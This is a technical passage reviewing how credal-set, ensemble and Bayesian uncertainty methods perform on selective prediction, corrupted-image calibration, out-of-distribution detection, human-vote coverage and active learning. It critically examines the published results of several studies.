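The ambiguous digits lower the area even more when epistemic uncertainty determines the rejection order. The ensemble members all predict an even split for each digit, so every epistemic measure scores them zero and ranks them among the most certain images, where mistakes reduce the area most. A perfect epistemic measure could therefore have a mediocre AUARC on a dataset with many ambiguous images.

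Rejecting cases by epistemic uncertainty makes more sense when the rejected cases go to a human expert. The expert may do no better than the classifier on a digit that really could be a 1 or a 7, so referring it could waste time. On an unusual image, the expert may know something the classifier has not learned. AUARC does not capture this benefit because it measures accuracy only on the images the classifier keeps.

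The choice may matter less on CIFAR10. Hofman and colleagues suggest, when discussing active learning, that its images contain little aleatoric uncertainty. Deep ensembles have an area under the curve of 99.7 on CIFAR10 in one study and at most 98.5 in the other, but these areas still can't be compared directly because the studies trained their networks differently and used different rejection rules.

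Tabular data provide a more direct comparison of the two rules. Shaker and Hüllermeier used accuracy-rejection tests on such data in 2021, before the recent work on images, to compare Bayesian and credal scores for ensembles. González-García and colleagues report that the two-class measures from the 2022 review behaved in selective prediction much as theory suggested. With two classes, their own distance-based measures give the same total and aleatoric values as the earlier measures, and half the epistemic value.

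González-García and colleagues rejected inputs by each kind of uncertainty in turn, using the credal sets from random forests described earlier. The entropy-based scores are the smallest entropy in the set for aleatoric uncertainty, the largest for total, and the difference for epistemic. The table gives the average AUARC in percent:

| Rejection by | Entropy, up to ten classes | Distance, up to ten classes | Entropy, more than ten | Distance, more than ten |
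|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 89.2 | 89.2 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Total uncertainty | 88.4 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 79.5 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

On the 59 datasets with up to ten classes, total uncertainty scored higher than epistemic uncertainty, by 8.9 points with the entropy formulas and 1.8 with the distance formulas. Most of the 8.9-point gap comes from the entropy difference being a poor epistemic score, since the generalized Hartley measure, which is also epistemic, reached 87.1 on the same datasets. The choice of epistemic formula therefore mattered more than the choice between a good epistemic score and a total one.

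Aleatoric uncertainty had the best score, but its lead over total uncertainty is only about 0.6 points, less than the standard error of about 1.3 points that the variation between datasets implies. A test on the paired differences might still find the lead reliable, because all the scores come from the same forests. With aleatoric uncertainty, accuracy also rose or held steady at 78% of the steps along the curve, compared with 73% for total uncertainty.

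The result is surprising because disagreement between forests has almost no effect on the aleatoric scores. The distance-based score is the lowest aleatoric uncertainty of any distribution in the set, with the highest used only to break ties. If one forest gives a class a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02, the score is very low even though the forests predict opposite classes. Such a score could do well only if confident disagreement was rare or seldom led to mistakes. Most of the mistakes in these datasets probably came from overlapping classes, and a single good forest can reflect that overlap by giving no class a high probability.

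Credal sets and ensembles are meant to improve on a single network by showing where a model lacks knowledge. On these tabular datasets, a classifier could flag most of its mistakes without that information, so a high AUARC there is weak evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

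## Results on corrupted and shifted data

An ordinary test set is a weak test of epistemic uncertainty because its images come from the same source as the training images. Corrupted test sets such as CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C add conditions that were absent from training but keep the same classes, so researchers can measure accuracy and calibration as well as detection. Both sets apply 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, so researchers can also check whether a network's uncertainty rises with severity, as it should, since the error rate also rises.

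Detection scores require more careful interpretation for corrupted images than for unfamiliar objects. If a network still recognises a slightly noisy ship, there is little reason for it to be less certain about that image than about a clean one. A low AUROC at the mildest corruption level can therefore be the right result.

### Calibration on CIFAR10-C

In the credal-wrapper experiments, Wang and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR10 images and calculated ECE for both the ensemble members' average prediction and the intersection probability. The figures below for corrupted images are averages over all types and levels of corruption.

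| Network | Method | Clean, average | Clean, intersection | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Deep ensemble | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.314 | 0.200 |
| VGG16 | Variational inference, first version | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.470 | 0.416 |
| VGG16 | Variational inference, second version | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.498 | 0.452 |
| ResNet18 | Deep ensemble | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.304 | 0.224 |
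| ResNet18 | Variational inference, first version | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.498 | 0.460 |
| ResNet18 | Variational inference, second version | 0.057 | 0.055 | 0.498 | 0.464 |

The intersection probability has the lower ECE on corrupted images in every row. Both ensemble gains are larger than the sum of the two published spreads, but the four Bayesian gains are not. That standard is strict, though, when both figures come from the same networks. Even after wrapping, the Bayesian networks were worse calibrated on corrupted images than a plain ensemble.

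On clean images, wrapping made the ensembles' calibration worse and the Bayesian networks' calibration better. A general reduction in confidence would explain both results. The VGG16 ensembles classified 24.8% of the corrupted images correctly, so an ECE of 0.314 implies an average confidence of about 56%, assuming that they were overconfident throughout. By the same calculation, the intersection probability lowered their average confidence to about 44%. On clean images, the ensembles' confidence already matched their accuracy, so lowering it probably made them underconfident. The Bayesian networks were probably overconfident even on clean images, so lower confidence would have helped them.

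With two classes, the intersection probability is always the midpoint of the interval, so it depends only on the most and least confident members. One much less confident member can therefore pull it well below the ensemble average. If four members give cat a probability of 0.95 and one gives it 0.35, the average is 0.83 but the midpoint is 0.65. The rule can also raise confidence. With four members at 0.55 and one at 0.95, the average is 0.63 and the midpoint is 0.75. Trained networks are usually very confident, so the first case is probably more common.

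The effect of the number of samples fits this explanation. With five samples from a Bayesian ResNet18, the intersection probability lowered the clean ECE only from 0.058 to 0.055. With 1,000 samples, which give wider intervals, it lowered the ECE from 0.057 to 0.034.

Temperature scaling also lowers confidence and doesn't need a credal set, but the baselines in these experiments are untreated averages and a distilled network. Standard temperature scaling might not have helped the ensembles much, because they were already well calibrated on clean images and a temperature fitted to those images would be close to 1. A more informative control would choose a temperature that makes the plain ensemble as underconfident on clean images as the wrapped one, and then compare the two on corrupted images. If the wrapped ensemble still had a lower ECE, the members' disagreement would be helping to identify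 which images deserve less confidence.

A classifier can also easily achieve a low ECE on badly damaged images without good uncertainty estimates. One that is right a quarter of the time and always reports 25% confidence has an ECE of zero. Ensemble distribution distillation trains one network to predict a distribution over the ensemble's predictions. In the VGG16 experiments, it had the lowest ECE on corrupted images, 0.122, but also the lowest accuracy, 19.4%. With ResNet18, its ECE was 0.276, worse than the wrapper's.

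Wang and colleagues also report that the wrapper improves the negative log-likelihood on corrupted images. This measure penalises a low probability for the correct class, so it reflects more than average confidence. But it also improves when an overconfident classifier becomes less confident, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an image of a ship at the highest level of contrast corruption, which the intersection probability classifies correctly and the average does not. Overall, though, the wrapper corrected no more errors than it introduced, since the wrapped ensembles' accuracy on corrupted images was slightly lower, by 0.4 points with VGG16 and 0.2 with ResNet18.

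All the methods had surprisingly low accuracy on corrupted images. They scored between 19% and 27%, where guessing would give 10%, even though that average includes the mildest corruptions. The ensemble of Bayesian networks that Caprio and colleagues tested on CIFAR10-C had an average accuracy-rejection area of 0.882, which requires an accuracy of at least 55% even with a perfect ranking. The two studies used different networks and slightly different sets of corruptions, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. One possible cause is that the program prepared the clean and corrupted images differently. The ECE figures may therefore describe networks that barely worked, and the gain could be different for a classifier that still gets most corrupted images right.

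Wang and colleagues plot the results by corruption severity for CIFAR100-C and for larger networks on CIFAR10-C. They report lower ECE for the intersection probability with ResNet50, EfficientNet-B2 and ViT on both datasets. Adding ensemble members also lowered ECE on CIFAR10-C for both kinds of prediction, and the intersection probability had the lower ECE at every ensemble size from 3 to 25.

### Detecting damaged images

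The same plots show that the wrapper is better at detecting corrupted images on both datasets. They compare the entropy difference with mutual information, so some of the gain could again come from the change of measure.

A test on ship photographs gave the opposite result for this pair of measures. The table gives AUROCs in percent from Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of sets and distributions, with damaged photographs (SeaShip-C) beside the earlier figures for ships from other collections (SeaShip-O):

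| Measure | SeaShip-C | SeaShip-O |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Hartley | 85.6 | 88.6 |
| Wasserstein measure | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Mutual information | 82.5 | 86.9 |
| Entropy difference | 79.3 | 85.2 |

On the corrupted photographs, the ensemble leads by 3.2 points with the usual pairing of measures, the largest gap for that pairing across the study's eight detection tests. With the generalized Hartley and Wasserstein measures, the credal set leads by half a point.

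The entropy difference's performance also drops the most when the test changes from new ships to damaged ones. This may be because damage makes every member uncertain about a familiar object, so all the distributions in the credal set have high entropy and the gap between the largest and smallest is small. An unfamiliar object is more likely to leave some members confident and others not, which produces a large gap.

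Credal deep ensembles should suit this test because their training simulates a gap between training data and future data. Wang and colleagues report that credal ensembles detect the corrupted images in CIFAR10-C better than ordinary ensembles do, but they claim better calibration only for images like those in the training data.

The robust part of the loss simulates a shift in the data by giving more weight to hard training images. This could prepare a network for data with more dark or badly framed photographs, if the training set contains some. But reweighting clean photographs cannot produce heavy noise or blur, so training includes no such damage. Any advantage on CIFAR10-C therefore has to come from intervals that happen to widen on damaged images.

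### Tissue images from other scanners

Hospitals are more likely to face a change of equipment than artificially damaged images. Camelyon17 includes such a change, and Wang and colleagues (2026) also computed accuracy-rejection curves for its tissue images from unfamiliar scanners. The areas under these curves ranged from 96.1 to 96.8 percent across the six measures, compared with 95.9 to 96.3 percent for familiar scanners.

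The areas depend partly on accuracy, so they should have fallen if the shift had made the task harder. The new scanners' images were apparently no harder to classify, so the test provides little evidence about how any method copes with shift, whichever measure ranks first.

The small rise may be an accident of training, because MC dropout's ten runs on the familiar scanners varied widely. Nine runs with areas near 95 and one near 57 would roughly produce its average of 91 and spread of 12 points. One such failure would lower the average over all 60 runs across the six families by about 0.6 points, which is most of the difference between the two sets of scanners. The median run, or each family's accuracy before any rejection, would better indicate whether a shift had occurred.

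Few credal papers have yet tested on real shifts of this kind. In 2025, Wang and colleagues named medical image analysis as a main goal for future work on the wrapper.

### How an imprecise Bayesian network combines its priors

The main claim for imprecise Bayesian networks is that they are robust to shift. A standard Bayesian network depends on one prior over its weights and one likelihood, which for a classifier mostly means one network architecture. Caprio and colleagues let the user choose several of each and suggest that two to five are usually enough. For example, the priors could be normal distributions centred below zero, at zero and above zero, each with a variance of 3 or 7.

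The program trains one Bayesian network for every combination of prior and likelihood, so three priors and two architectures take six training runs.

Besides the credal set, the program can return a group of likely answers. For each network, it finds the smallest group of answers to which that network gives a combined probability of at least, say, 90%. It then returns every answer that appears in any of these groups.

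Suppose three networks give five classes these probabilities:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Network 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Network 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The first network needs only two classes to reach 90%, but the other two need three, so the program returns classes 1, 2 and 3.

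Caprio and colleagues describe the method as an infinite ensemble that needs only finitely many networks. The reason is that a mixture of two priors leads to a mixture of their posteriors. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the priors and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the probabilities they assign to the training data, then the prior $\beta P_1 + (1-\beta)P_2$ has the posterior

$$w\,P_1(\cdot\mid D) + (1-w)\,P_2(\cdot\mid D), \qquad w = \frac{\beta m_1}{\beta m_1 + (1-\beta)m_2}.$$

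As β goes from 0 to 1, so does w. The convex hull of the two posteriors therefore contains the posterior for every mixture of the two priors. But the infinite ensemble leaves out many priors that a user might consider intermediate. For example, a normal distribution of medium width is not a mixture of a narrow and a wide one.

These relations are exact only for exact posteriors, but in practice each network approximates its posterior with variational inference. Caprio and colleagues warn that this could make different posteriors identical, which would reduce the set to a single point and hide the uncertainty, though they consider this very unlikely.

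They argue for robustness by defining the distance between a credal set and the true distribution as the distance from the truth to the nearest distribution in the set. This can't be greater than the distance from the truth to any one member, such as the prediction of a single Bayesian network. The argument is correct, but it holds for any set, including the convex hull of an ordinary deep ensemble. Even the set of all possible distributions, which is useless for prediction, has a distance of zero from the truth. Users also can't tell from the argument which distribution in the set is nearest to the truth.

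The 90% guarantee has a similar limit. It means that every distribution in the credal set gives the returned answers a total probability of at least 90%. If the true distribution lies outside the set, as can happen under distribution shift, the correct answer can be missing more than 10% of the time.

### The image experiments

Caprio and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR10, SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and on corrupted versions of each. For every dataset they trained four Bayesian versions of ResNet20, a small image network, using 20 samples per prediction. The four versions differ in the random seeds that initialise their priors, so the experiments hardly test the central idea of choosing priors that express different beliefs. The two later reimplementations, which fell short of a plain deep ensemble on CIFAR10, varied the priors' widths more deliberately.

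The baselines are the most accurate of the four networks on its own and an ensemble that averages all four. An ensemble of ordinary networks is missing. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged over the kinds of damage and the five levels of severity:

| Training data | Single Bayesian network | Ensemble of Bayesian networks | Imprecise Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
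| CIFAR10 | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | 0.597 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.433 | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| SVHN | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.695 |

The credal method leads the ensemble by almost three points on two datasets and trails by 0.2 points or less on the other two. Its largest lead is on Fashion-MNIST at the fourth level of severity, 0.489 to 0.421, but the ensemble leads there at the second level, 0.655 to 0.641. The published table includes no measure of spread, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

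The single network's large deficit looks like an artefact. Its area is 0.645 on the most mildly corrupted MNIST digits, although all four networks classified 98% or 99% of clean digits correctly. Random rejection gives an area equal to the accuracy, so either mild corruption badly degraded this network but not the ensemble, or the network's curve did not cover the full range of rejection rates. The second is more likely, because the experiment set thresholds on the uncertainty score, whose range differs between methods.

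The epistemic score in these experiments also makes no use of the convex hull. In place of the full entropy difference, Caprio and colleagues calculate a lower bound, the largest entropy of any member minus the smallest:

$$\max_m H(p_m) - \min_m H(p_m).$$

The true entropy difference can exceed this lower bound by up to the logarithm of the number of members. That is about 0.6 in the paper's units, whereas most of the reported average scores are between 0.06 and 0.25. The paper argues that the lower bound is enough because the upper bound is always the same distance above it and so follows the same trend, but the true value can fall anywhere between the two. For example, if one network is certain of cat and another is certain of dog, both have zero entropy and the lower bound is zero, even though the networks disagree completely.

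This helps explain why the score sometimes falls as damage gets worse. On CIFAR10 it rises with severity, as it should, but on MNIST it is lower at high severity than at low severity for 11 of the 15 kinds of damage. When digits change size, for example, it falls from 0.196 to 0.121, while the single network's epistemic score rises from 0.269 to 0.859. The smallest entropy among the four networks, which serves as the aleatoric score, rises from 0.080 to 0.232, so all four became less certain and their entropies moved closer together. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that the trend on MNIST is less consistent.

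They also used each dataset as unfamiliar data for networks trained on the other three. The averages over the 12 pairs, in percent, are:

| Method | AUROC, epistemic score | AUROC, aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise Bayesian network | 92.4 | 85.0 |
| Single Bayesian network | 85.5 | 89.2 |
| Ensemble of Bayesian networks | 82.6 | 7.8 |

The credal method beats the ensemble on all 12 pairs and the single network on 11 of them when scored by epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble's aleatoric score is 7.8, far below guessing, because its aleatoric uncertainty drops when images are damaged or unfamiliar. Caprio and colleagues call this counterintuitive and count it against the ensemble.

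The formula is more likely to be at fault than the ensemble. It comes from a method for predicting numbers, where each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the average variance represents aleatoric uncertainty. A classifier has no such variance. The published values look like the variance of the ten class probabilities around their own mean. That quantity measures confidence, since it is 0.09 when one class has all the probability and 0 when all ten are equal. The ensemble's averages are between 0.063 and 0.083 on clean images and drop to between 0.033 and 0.056 on unfamiliar ones.

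Reversing the score's sign would change the average AUROC from 7.8 to 92.2, close to the credal method's 92.4. The reversed score's AUROC would be higher than the credal method's on six of the 12 pairs and lower on the other six. These image experiments therefore give little reason to prefer the credal set to an ensemble of the same networks.

### Race cars and insulin pumps

Two case studies tested the method on regression. In one, Caprio and colleagues predicted the next positions of a simulated race car from its recent positions, heading and speed. To create a shift, they trained on cars that kept to the centre, left or right of the track and tested on cars that took the fastest line, which curves more sharply.

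Both methods return a region that should contain the car's future path with a chosen probability. The ensemble uses the region of its averaged distribution, and the credal method joins the regions of all its members. The table shows how often, in percent, the region contained the whole path:

| Intended coverage | Ensemble, familiar lines | Credal, familiar lines | Ensemble, new line | Credal, new line |
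|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 63.8 | 91.4 | 53.2 | 82.5 |
| 95 | 82.6 | 94.8 | 70.3 | 88.4 |
| 99 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 86.0 | 94.3 |

The credal regions contain the path far more often, and on familiar lines they come close to the intended coverage. On the new line they fall short of it at every level, so the guarantee does not hold under the shift.

Larger regions contain more paths, and Caprio and colleagues say that theirs are broader, but they report coverage without the regions' sizes. An ensemble user could also get broader regions by asking for 99% coverage when 90% is enough. On the new line, this would give 86.0% coverage, more than the credal method's 82.5% at its 90% setting. The comparison would then depend on which of those two regions is smaller, because a planner that has to avoid an unnecessarily large area can't overtake.

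The other study controls an insulin pump for simulated diabetes patients. Small Bayesian networks predict blood glucose and give a lower and an upper value, and every five minutes a controller chooses the dose that should keep glucose near its target and the interval away from dangerous levels. The training data contain no meals, but the patients eat during the test. The score is the percentage reduction in time spent at dangerous levels, compared with an ensemble of the same networks:

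| Four networks that differ in | 90% intervals | 95% intervals | 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | −5.8 | +5.5 | +0.6 |
| Architecture | −6.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

The credal controller did worse than the ensemble at 90% in both versions. Caprio and colleagues conclude that the gains are more pronounced when users need higher coverage, but the gains are smaller at 99% than at 95%, and the average of all six figures is slightly negative. The paper gives no spreads or absolute times, so a 5% change could be minutes or seconds. The paper's only test of several likelihoods is in the second row, where the largest gain is less than 1%.

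## Whether out-of-distribution detection is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty

Most of the evidence for credal methods depends on the inference that a method that detects unfamiliar inputs better also estimates epistemic uncertainty better. Hofman and colleagues describe an input from a distribution absent from the predictor's training data as "the prototypical case of ignorance".

The inference fails if something other than epistemic uncertainty can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, or if a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty would separate them badly. A correct estimate can do so when the familiar dataset contains rare objects. Suppose 10% of the familiar test images show objects with few training examples, and a correct estimate gives them scores as high as those of unfamiliar images. The best possible AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. A worse estimate that gave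 these images low scores could reach 1. The credal wrapper's largest lead over the deep ensemble in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark was 2.4 points, so an effect of this kind could create or hide that lead.

Out-of-distribution datasets can also contain objects that a classifier can label sensibly. For example, CIFAR100 has a pickup truck class, and a network trained on CIFAR10 is penalized for confidently calling one a truck. Some older out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet even included objects from the ImageNet classes. To avoid this, all 5,879 images in NINCO were inspected by hand.

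### Which label, or which source

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of those features. The network's output indicates which label fits best, not whether the image came from a different source. The paper criticises using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the objection applies equally to using detection to grade uncertainty, because if uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

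Their simplest demonstration uses a ResNet18 trained only on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR10. They tested it on images of dogs and scored each image by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the typical features of the nearest class. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had never required features that separate dogs from cats.

To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have the unfamiliar images to train on, yet this classifier still made mistakes on the harder datasets. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its error in separating ImageNet from images of objects outside the ImageNet classes was above 5%. They treat this as the lowest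 error any detector using those features could reach, though a nonlinear classifier might do better.

Scores based on the predicted probabilities fail in two further ways. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network can reasonably spread its predicted probabilities over several labels even when the photograph is familiar. The AUROC for telling these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures as about familiar images. Averaged over 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

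Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three answers, so the model's confidence on those pairs may be justified.

The evidence based on predicted probabilities comes mostly from single networks, whose scores mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information and the credal measures are designed to ignore the ambiguity of a photograph with several objects. They are less reliable for detecting an unfamiliar class such as dogs, because every member of an ensemble trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks could learn similar features and call a dog a cat.

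It is debatable whether the ensemble members would be wrong to agree on "cat" for a photograph of a dog. "Cat" is arguably the best of the three available answers, and more photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks might only confirm it. The classifier can't represent a fourth kind of object, because neither a distribution over three labels nor a credal set of such distributions can express one.

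### What happens with unlimited data

Li and colleagues also argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not solve out-of-distribution detection. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior over a network's weights narrows, and in the limit only one setting of the weights remains plausible. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones, so it cannot be used to detect them.

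They illustrated this with a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a classifier that sorts images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using fixed features from a ResNet18. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, until its performance was close to that of a network with a single setting of its weights.

The argument relies on unlimited data narrowing the weights to a single setting. This holds for one linear layer on fixed features, since enough examples determine its weights. It is doubtful for a whole network, because networks at different minima of the training loss may still disagree after training on more images of the familiar kind. The experiment therefore covers the case where the argument is most secure, and it includes no credal method.

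### Two defences of the test

One can defend detection as a minimum requirement. A CIFAR10 classifier whose epistemic uncertainty is no higher for house numbers than for animals and vehicles is clearly estimating it poorly. On this view the test can expose bad methods, such as the sub-ensemble that scored 0.50 on CIFAR10, but it can't rank the methods that pass. If two methods both score above 90, a two-point lead would be weak evidence that the leader estimates epistemic uncertainty better.

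The other defence is that detection is useful in itself. Someone who runs a classifier wants to know when it receives an image of the wrong kind, whether or not the score measures epistemic uncertainty. On this view, the credal wrapper's lead counts fully in its favour. But the comparison must also include detectors that aren't designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty, since the user has no reason to exclude them.

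Users don't always want detection, either. A hospital that buys a new scanner would usually prefer a classifier that works on the new images to one that flags them all. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of extra images. It improved detection of new classes on most of their tests but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

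### Detectors that estimate no epistemic uncertainty

The simplest specialised detector flags an image when a single network's highest class probability is low. Others use the network's raw scores before softmax, or distances between features, as the Mahalanobis detector does. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features with raw scores. Li and colleagues found that such combinations did not consistently beat the highest class probability or the Mahalanobis distance.

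Hofman and colleagues follow the ImageNet test design of OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark of specialised detectors, but their comparison includes neither the Mahalanobis detector nor ViM. Scores for these detectors from other studies would not be comparable, even with the same datasets and ResNet50 architecture, because Hofman and colleagues trained their networks for another 20 epochs. A fair comparison would run the detectors on those networks.

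The closest substitute in their benchmark is deep deterministic uncertainty, which also relies on an image's features. On far out-of-distribution data for CIFAR10, it scored 93.5 with one network, between the deep ensemble and the wrapper. On near out-of-distribution data for ImageNet, it scored only 68.1, almost ten points below an ordinary network. Its proponents interpret its score as epistemic uncertainty, so it is only partly an example of a detector that doesn't use epistemic uncertainty.

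Temperature scaling is a clearer example. It uses one network's probabilities, which can express only aleatoric uncertainty, yet it scored slightly higher than the deep ensemble on near ImageNet data. It doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty at all, so its higher score can't reflect a better estimate of it. Likewise, if any specialised detector beat both ensembles and credal methods, that wouldn't show that it estimates epistemic uncertainty better. Users would have a good reason to choose the detector, but the result would weaken detection scores as evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

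A better model of the familiar data would not necessarily help. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector that uses the exact familiar distribution and flags numbers that are unlikely under it has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that uses a badly wrong model, which places the familiar data far below 0, gets 0.92 because it flags only large numbers.

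### Checking credal sets against human votes

Credal sets can be tested without unfamiliar inputs by measuring their coverage of human votes. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 votes per image, Hofman and colleagues found that credal methods achieve higher coverage only with larger sets. Credal relative likelihood and credal ensembling let the user choose a point on this trade-off, while the credal wrapper's point is fixed.

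They also trained ensembles of ten pretrained ResNet50s on three smaller datasets. MiceBone has microscope images of collagen fibres in three classes, QualityMRI has 310 magnetic resonance scans labelled by quality, and Synthetic has coloured circles and ellipses, some deliberately ambiguous. Coverage in the table means every class's vote share fell inside its probability interval, with a tolerance of 0.005. The last column gives the share of probability that must move to turn the average prediction into the vote shares.

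| Dataset | Method | Coverage | Average interval width | Distance from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | Credal wrapper | 2.9% | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MiceBone | Relative likelihood | 4.5% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| QualityMRI | Credal wrapper | 23.3% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| QualityMRI | Relative likelihood | 83.3% | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Synthetic | Credal wrapper | 29.6% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Synthetic | Relative likelihood | 8.4% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

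On MiceBone, the sets almost never contain the votes. With three classes, the distance in the last column equals the error on the worst class, so the wrapper's average prediction is off by an average of 0.22 on that class, while its intervals are only 0.14 wide. The ten networks' predictions are much closer to one another than to the annotators' votes. Detection scores do not show this serious weakness, which applies equally to a plain ensemble because the intervals come from its members.

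Part of the low coverage comes from sampling noise in the annotators' votes. MiceBone has about 15 votes per image, so if the true probability of a class is one half, the vote share has a standard error of 0.13, about the width of a typical interval. A credal set could easily contain the true probabilities but miss the observed vote share. When all annotators agree, the set can contain the vote share only if at least one network gives the class they chose a probability of 0.995 or more.

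Relative likelihood covers 83% of the QualityMRI votes, but its intervals average two thirds of the possible width. An interval from 0.17 to 0.83 for every class and scan would be about as wide without using any information from the scans. The test set is also small, at about 60 scans.

High coverage therefore doesn't prove that epistemic estimates are good. For example, Hofman and colleagues also implemented a conformalized credal predictor, whose sets include every distribution within a fixed distance of one network's prediction. The distance is chosen on held-out images so that the sets contain the votes as often as intended. Because the distance is the same for every image, the sets can have good coverage without indicating which images the network has learned least about. A stricter test would check whether sets are wider where the average prediction is further from the votes.

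### Choosing which inputs to label

Active learning seems to test epistemic uncertainty more directly, since labelling the inputs where it is highest should improve a classifier the most. On CIFAR10, however, choosing images by total uncertainty worked about as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty.

The tabular results are stronger evidence against the idea. On the synthetic dataset where the deep ensemble fell behind a single network, the single network averaged 87.5% with inputs chosen at random. With inputs chosen by epistemic uncertainty, the deep ensemble reached only 78.3%, the Laplace approximation 57.4% and credal relative likelihood 48.0%. All three did better with total uncertainty, which raised the Laplace approximation to 80.0% and credal relative likelihood to 51.0%, but none reached 87.5%.

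Hofman and colleagues report that no method beat margin sampling on tabular data. Margin sampling uses a single network and picks the inputs whose two highest probabilities are closest. The claim holds for the synthetic dataset, except that a version of margin sampling with smoothed training labels did better. On a dataset of capital letters, MC dropout with total uncertainty scored slightly higher than margin sampling, at 96.3% compared with 95.9%.

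Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are especially informative. They add that the poor results for epistemic uncertainty may come from bad estimates rather than from the concept.

In each round on the synthetic dataset, the program also chose only 100 inputs from a pool of about 800,000, or one in 8,000. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking, whereas AUROC depends on all of it. A small fraction of odd inputs with huge scores could fill every batch and teach the classifier little about the rest, even if the scores were sensible for nearly all other inputs.

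### One score for accuracy and imprecision

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, propose scoring the predictions themselves. In her thesis, Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, gives the motive: Bayesian networks and ensembles come with different uncertainty measures, which makes systematic comparison difficult. The framework first converts the members of an ensemble, or the samples of a Bayesian network, into a credal set. The lower probability of each group of classes is the smallest that any member gives it. For an input with correct label y and predicted set ŷ, the score is

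$$\mathcal{E} = d(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{NS}, \qquad \mathrm{NS} = \sum_A m(A)\ln|A| .$$

The distance d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the label to the nearest corner of the set. When a single class is correct, d is the negative logarithm of the highest probability the set gives it. The non-specificity NS is the generalized Hartley measure with natural logarithms, and the weight λ determines how heavily the score penalizes imprecision. Lower scores are better.

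In the weather example from the first section, suppose the day turns out sunny. The set's highest probability for sun is 0.6, so d is 0.51, and NS is 0.58. The average forecast gives sun a probability of 0.30, so its distance is 1.20, but it has no imprecision penalty. At a λ of 1, the set scores 1.09, which is better than the average's 1.20. The average scores better once λ exceeds 1.2.

The CIFAR10 results include a random-set network and an evidential network. The random-set network, designed by the same group, assigns probability to groups of classes. The evidential network directly predicts a distribution over distributions. CreINN is the earlier interval network. The scores at λ = 0.1 can be calculated from the two published terms.

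| Prediction | Distance | Non-specificity | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 15, as a set | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.070 | 0.415 |
| Deep ensemble of 15, averaged | 0.195 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Bayesian network, as a set | 0.243 | 0.166 | 0.260 | 0.409 |
| CreINN | 0.058 | 0.596 | 0.118 | 0.654 |
| Random-set network | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.399 | 0.407 |
| Evidential network | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.229 | 2.270 |

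Manchingal and colleagues ranked only the sets. The deep ensemble came first for every λ from 0.1 to 0.9. The random-set network came first at λ = 1 by 0.008, which is about one standard error if the published spreads describe variation over the 10,000 test images. CreINN was second at low λ and fell to fourth from 0.6 upwards. It can't overtake the ensemble at any λ because both of its terms are larger than the ensemble's.

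The weight is needed because a large enough set is always close to the label. The evidential network has the smallest distance, but its non-specificity is almost ln 10 (about 2.30), which is the value for a set that contains every possible distribution.

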